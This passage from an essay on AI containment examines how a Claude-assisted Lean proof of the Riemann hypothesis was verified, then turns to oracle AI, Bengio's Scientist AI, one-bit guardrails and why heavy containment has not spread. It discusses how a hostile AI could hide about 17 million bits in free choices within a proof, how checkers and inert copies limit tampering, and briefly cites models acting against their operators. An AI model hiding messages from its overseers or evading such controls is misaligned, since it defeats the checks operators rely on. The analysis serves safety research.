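In 2010 Christiano used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a problem one might give a hostile AI. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says that he chose a promising approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

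The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. It is much too long for people to check by hand, so a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it. The kernel uses basic logical axioms to make sure there are no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

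The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They had to rule out several ways in which a file could pass the kernel without proving the Riemann hypothesis:

- **The wrong statement.** A prover could prove something easier and give it the same name. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, which mathematicians had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before this proof existed.
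- **Extra assumptions.** A prover could add a convenient axiom. The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
- **A faulty checker.** The proof passed several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.
- **Tampering.** Lean files can contain code that runs on the computer that opens them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, away from any malicious code in the original.

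Using several checkers largely answers the worry about bugs that readers raised in 2010. If each of three checkers had a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaws were independent, all three would be flawed about once in 8,000 cases. Even then, a false proof would have to exploit a different flaw in each checker to pass all three.

A checker guarantees only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. The prover can still choose the route, the intermediate results, and their names and order, and can include material that the proof doesn't need. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". If each of the 17 million lines offered one free choice between two equally good forms, the proof could carry 17 million hidden bits, enough for about 3.6 million characters of plain text, or nearly 1,200 pages.

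Those choices hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They can ignore the 17 million lines and read the checkers' verdict, a single bit, which is all that Christiano's filter would have reported at first. Christiano's full search, with two questions per bit, would be infeasible for a proof this long. If a line averages 40 characters of eight bits each, the search would take about 11 billion AIs.

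Mathematicians usually want more than a verdict, because the ideas in a proof can help them solve other problems. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. To get the ideas, people have to study what Claude wrote. unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft explanation. This is a kind of trusted rewriting, because it keeps the argument but replaces the AI's wording with a person's. Alpöge also expects others to simplify the argument greatly, which would remove many of Claude's choices.

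The mathematicians' reasons for checking were different from Christiano's. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and people soon used it for mathematics as well. Alpöge used it because the proof was too long to check in any other way. The main worry was a mistake, and nobody suggested that Claude had hidden a threat in the proof. Only the inert copy guards against a potentially hostile file, and operators of an oracle would want that precaution too. So Christiano's scheme could have used Lean as a tool, but it isn't where Lean came from.

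Checking the answer also doesn't show how an AI found it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the same hypothesis. A checker would accept that AI's proof like any other, so this method depends on the box as much as the rest do.

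The larger limitation is that somebody has to define a correct answer precisely. Suppose operators ask an oracle for a program that sorts a list, and their definition requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would solve the problem. Nobody knows how to write a similar definition of a safe drug or a good research plan, so proof checkers can't be used for most of what people would ask an oracle.

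### An AI that only answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes the most complete revival of the oracle, a "Scientist AI". One part of the system produces theories that could explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities. The system takes no actions and has no goals of its own. It is modelled on an ideal scientist who wants to understand the world but not to change it. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

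An oracle and a Scientist AI both only answer questions, but the reasons for trusting them differ. Armstrong and Yampolskiy assumed that an AI might be hostile and tried to limit its output. Bengio wants to build an AI that has no reason to be hostile. If this works, its answers can be as long as users like, with no restricted format or paraphraser to make them less useful. But if training still produces a system with hidden aims, a long answer gives it plenty of room to pursue them, and episodic reward has the same weakness.

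An honest Scientist AI would still have to deal with self-fulfilling predictions, such as a public forecast that a bank will fail. Having no goals would keep it from exploiting them, but if several forecasts could each be self-fulfilling, something would still have to determine which one it gave.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit. In this role, the system's output is one bit, "allow" or "block", so it is much safer to use than a system that writes long reports, even for operators who aren't sure that it has no goals. It couldn't propose a dangerous action, though it could still do harm by allowing one.

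### What has not come back

No major developer seems to offer its best model as a yes-or-no oracle, or to use it as one for most of its own work. The ten-question method is an experiment. The counterfactual oracle, which requires operators to discard some answers unread, has no clear successor.

Short answers can be useful even though they contain little information, so their length may only partly explain this. Ten bits would have been enough to solve every competition problem in the experiment with Haiku and Opus, if Haiku had asked better questions. A laboratory can also gain a great deal from five bits about which compounds to test. But people mostly want programs, plans and explanations, which require long answers.

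Babcock and colleagues' prediction that competing developers would reject heavy containment fits the evidence better. But competition doesn't explain why companies accepted some burdensome restrictions and not others. CaMeL lowers an assistant's success rate by seven percentage points, and Anthropic has had to trace how data leaves its systems in order to cap the outflow.

The restrictions that have spread protect against dangers that developers already face. Strangers plant instructions in web pages, thieves want to steal weights, and AI models make mistakes in proofs. A company can often detect these problems and measure whether a defence helps. Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers would protect against one that deliberately misleads its operators. Developers who doubt that their models would do this have little reason to accept the limit, and those who take the danger seriously can't easily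 show that the limit has worked.

If this explanation is right, interest in limiting answers should grow as more evidence emerges of models acting against their operators' wishes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is such evidence, but it involved a failure of isolation, so developers may well respond by strengthening isolation rather than limiting answers.

Yes-or-no outputs have also returned in CaMeL's policy and Bengio's guardrail, which both approve or reject actions proposed by another system. A yes or no is enough for that task, although an adviser limited to those answers would be of little use.

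| Older idea | Newer form | What the newer form protects against | Where the newer form comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer formats | Typed values, and CaMeL's tagged data | Instructions planted by strangers | Privilege separation and Willison's split assistant |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Anthropic's cap on outgoing data | Theft of weights | Anthropic's security programme, as an experimental measure |
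| Yes-or-no oracle | Ten questions from Haiku to Opus, so far only an experiment | Theft of weights | Twenty Questions, interactive proofs and caps on outgoing data |
| Christiano's filter | AI-written proofs checked in Lean | Mistakes, and code that could tamper with the checker | Software verification |
| Oracle AI in general | Scientist AI | An AI with goals of its own | The ideal of a scientist who only wants to understand |
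| Counterfactual oracle | No clear successor | | |
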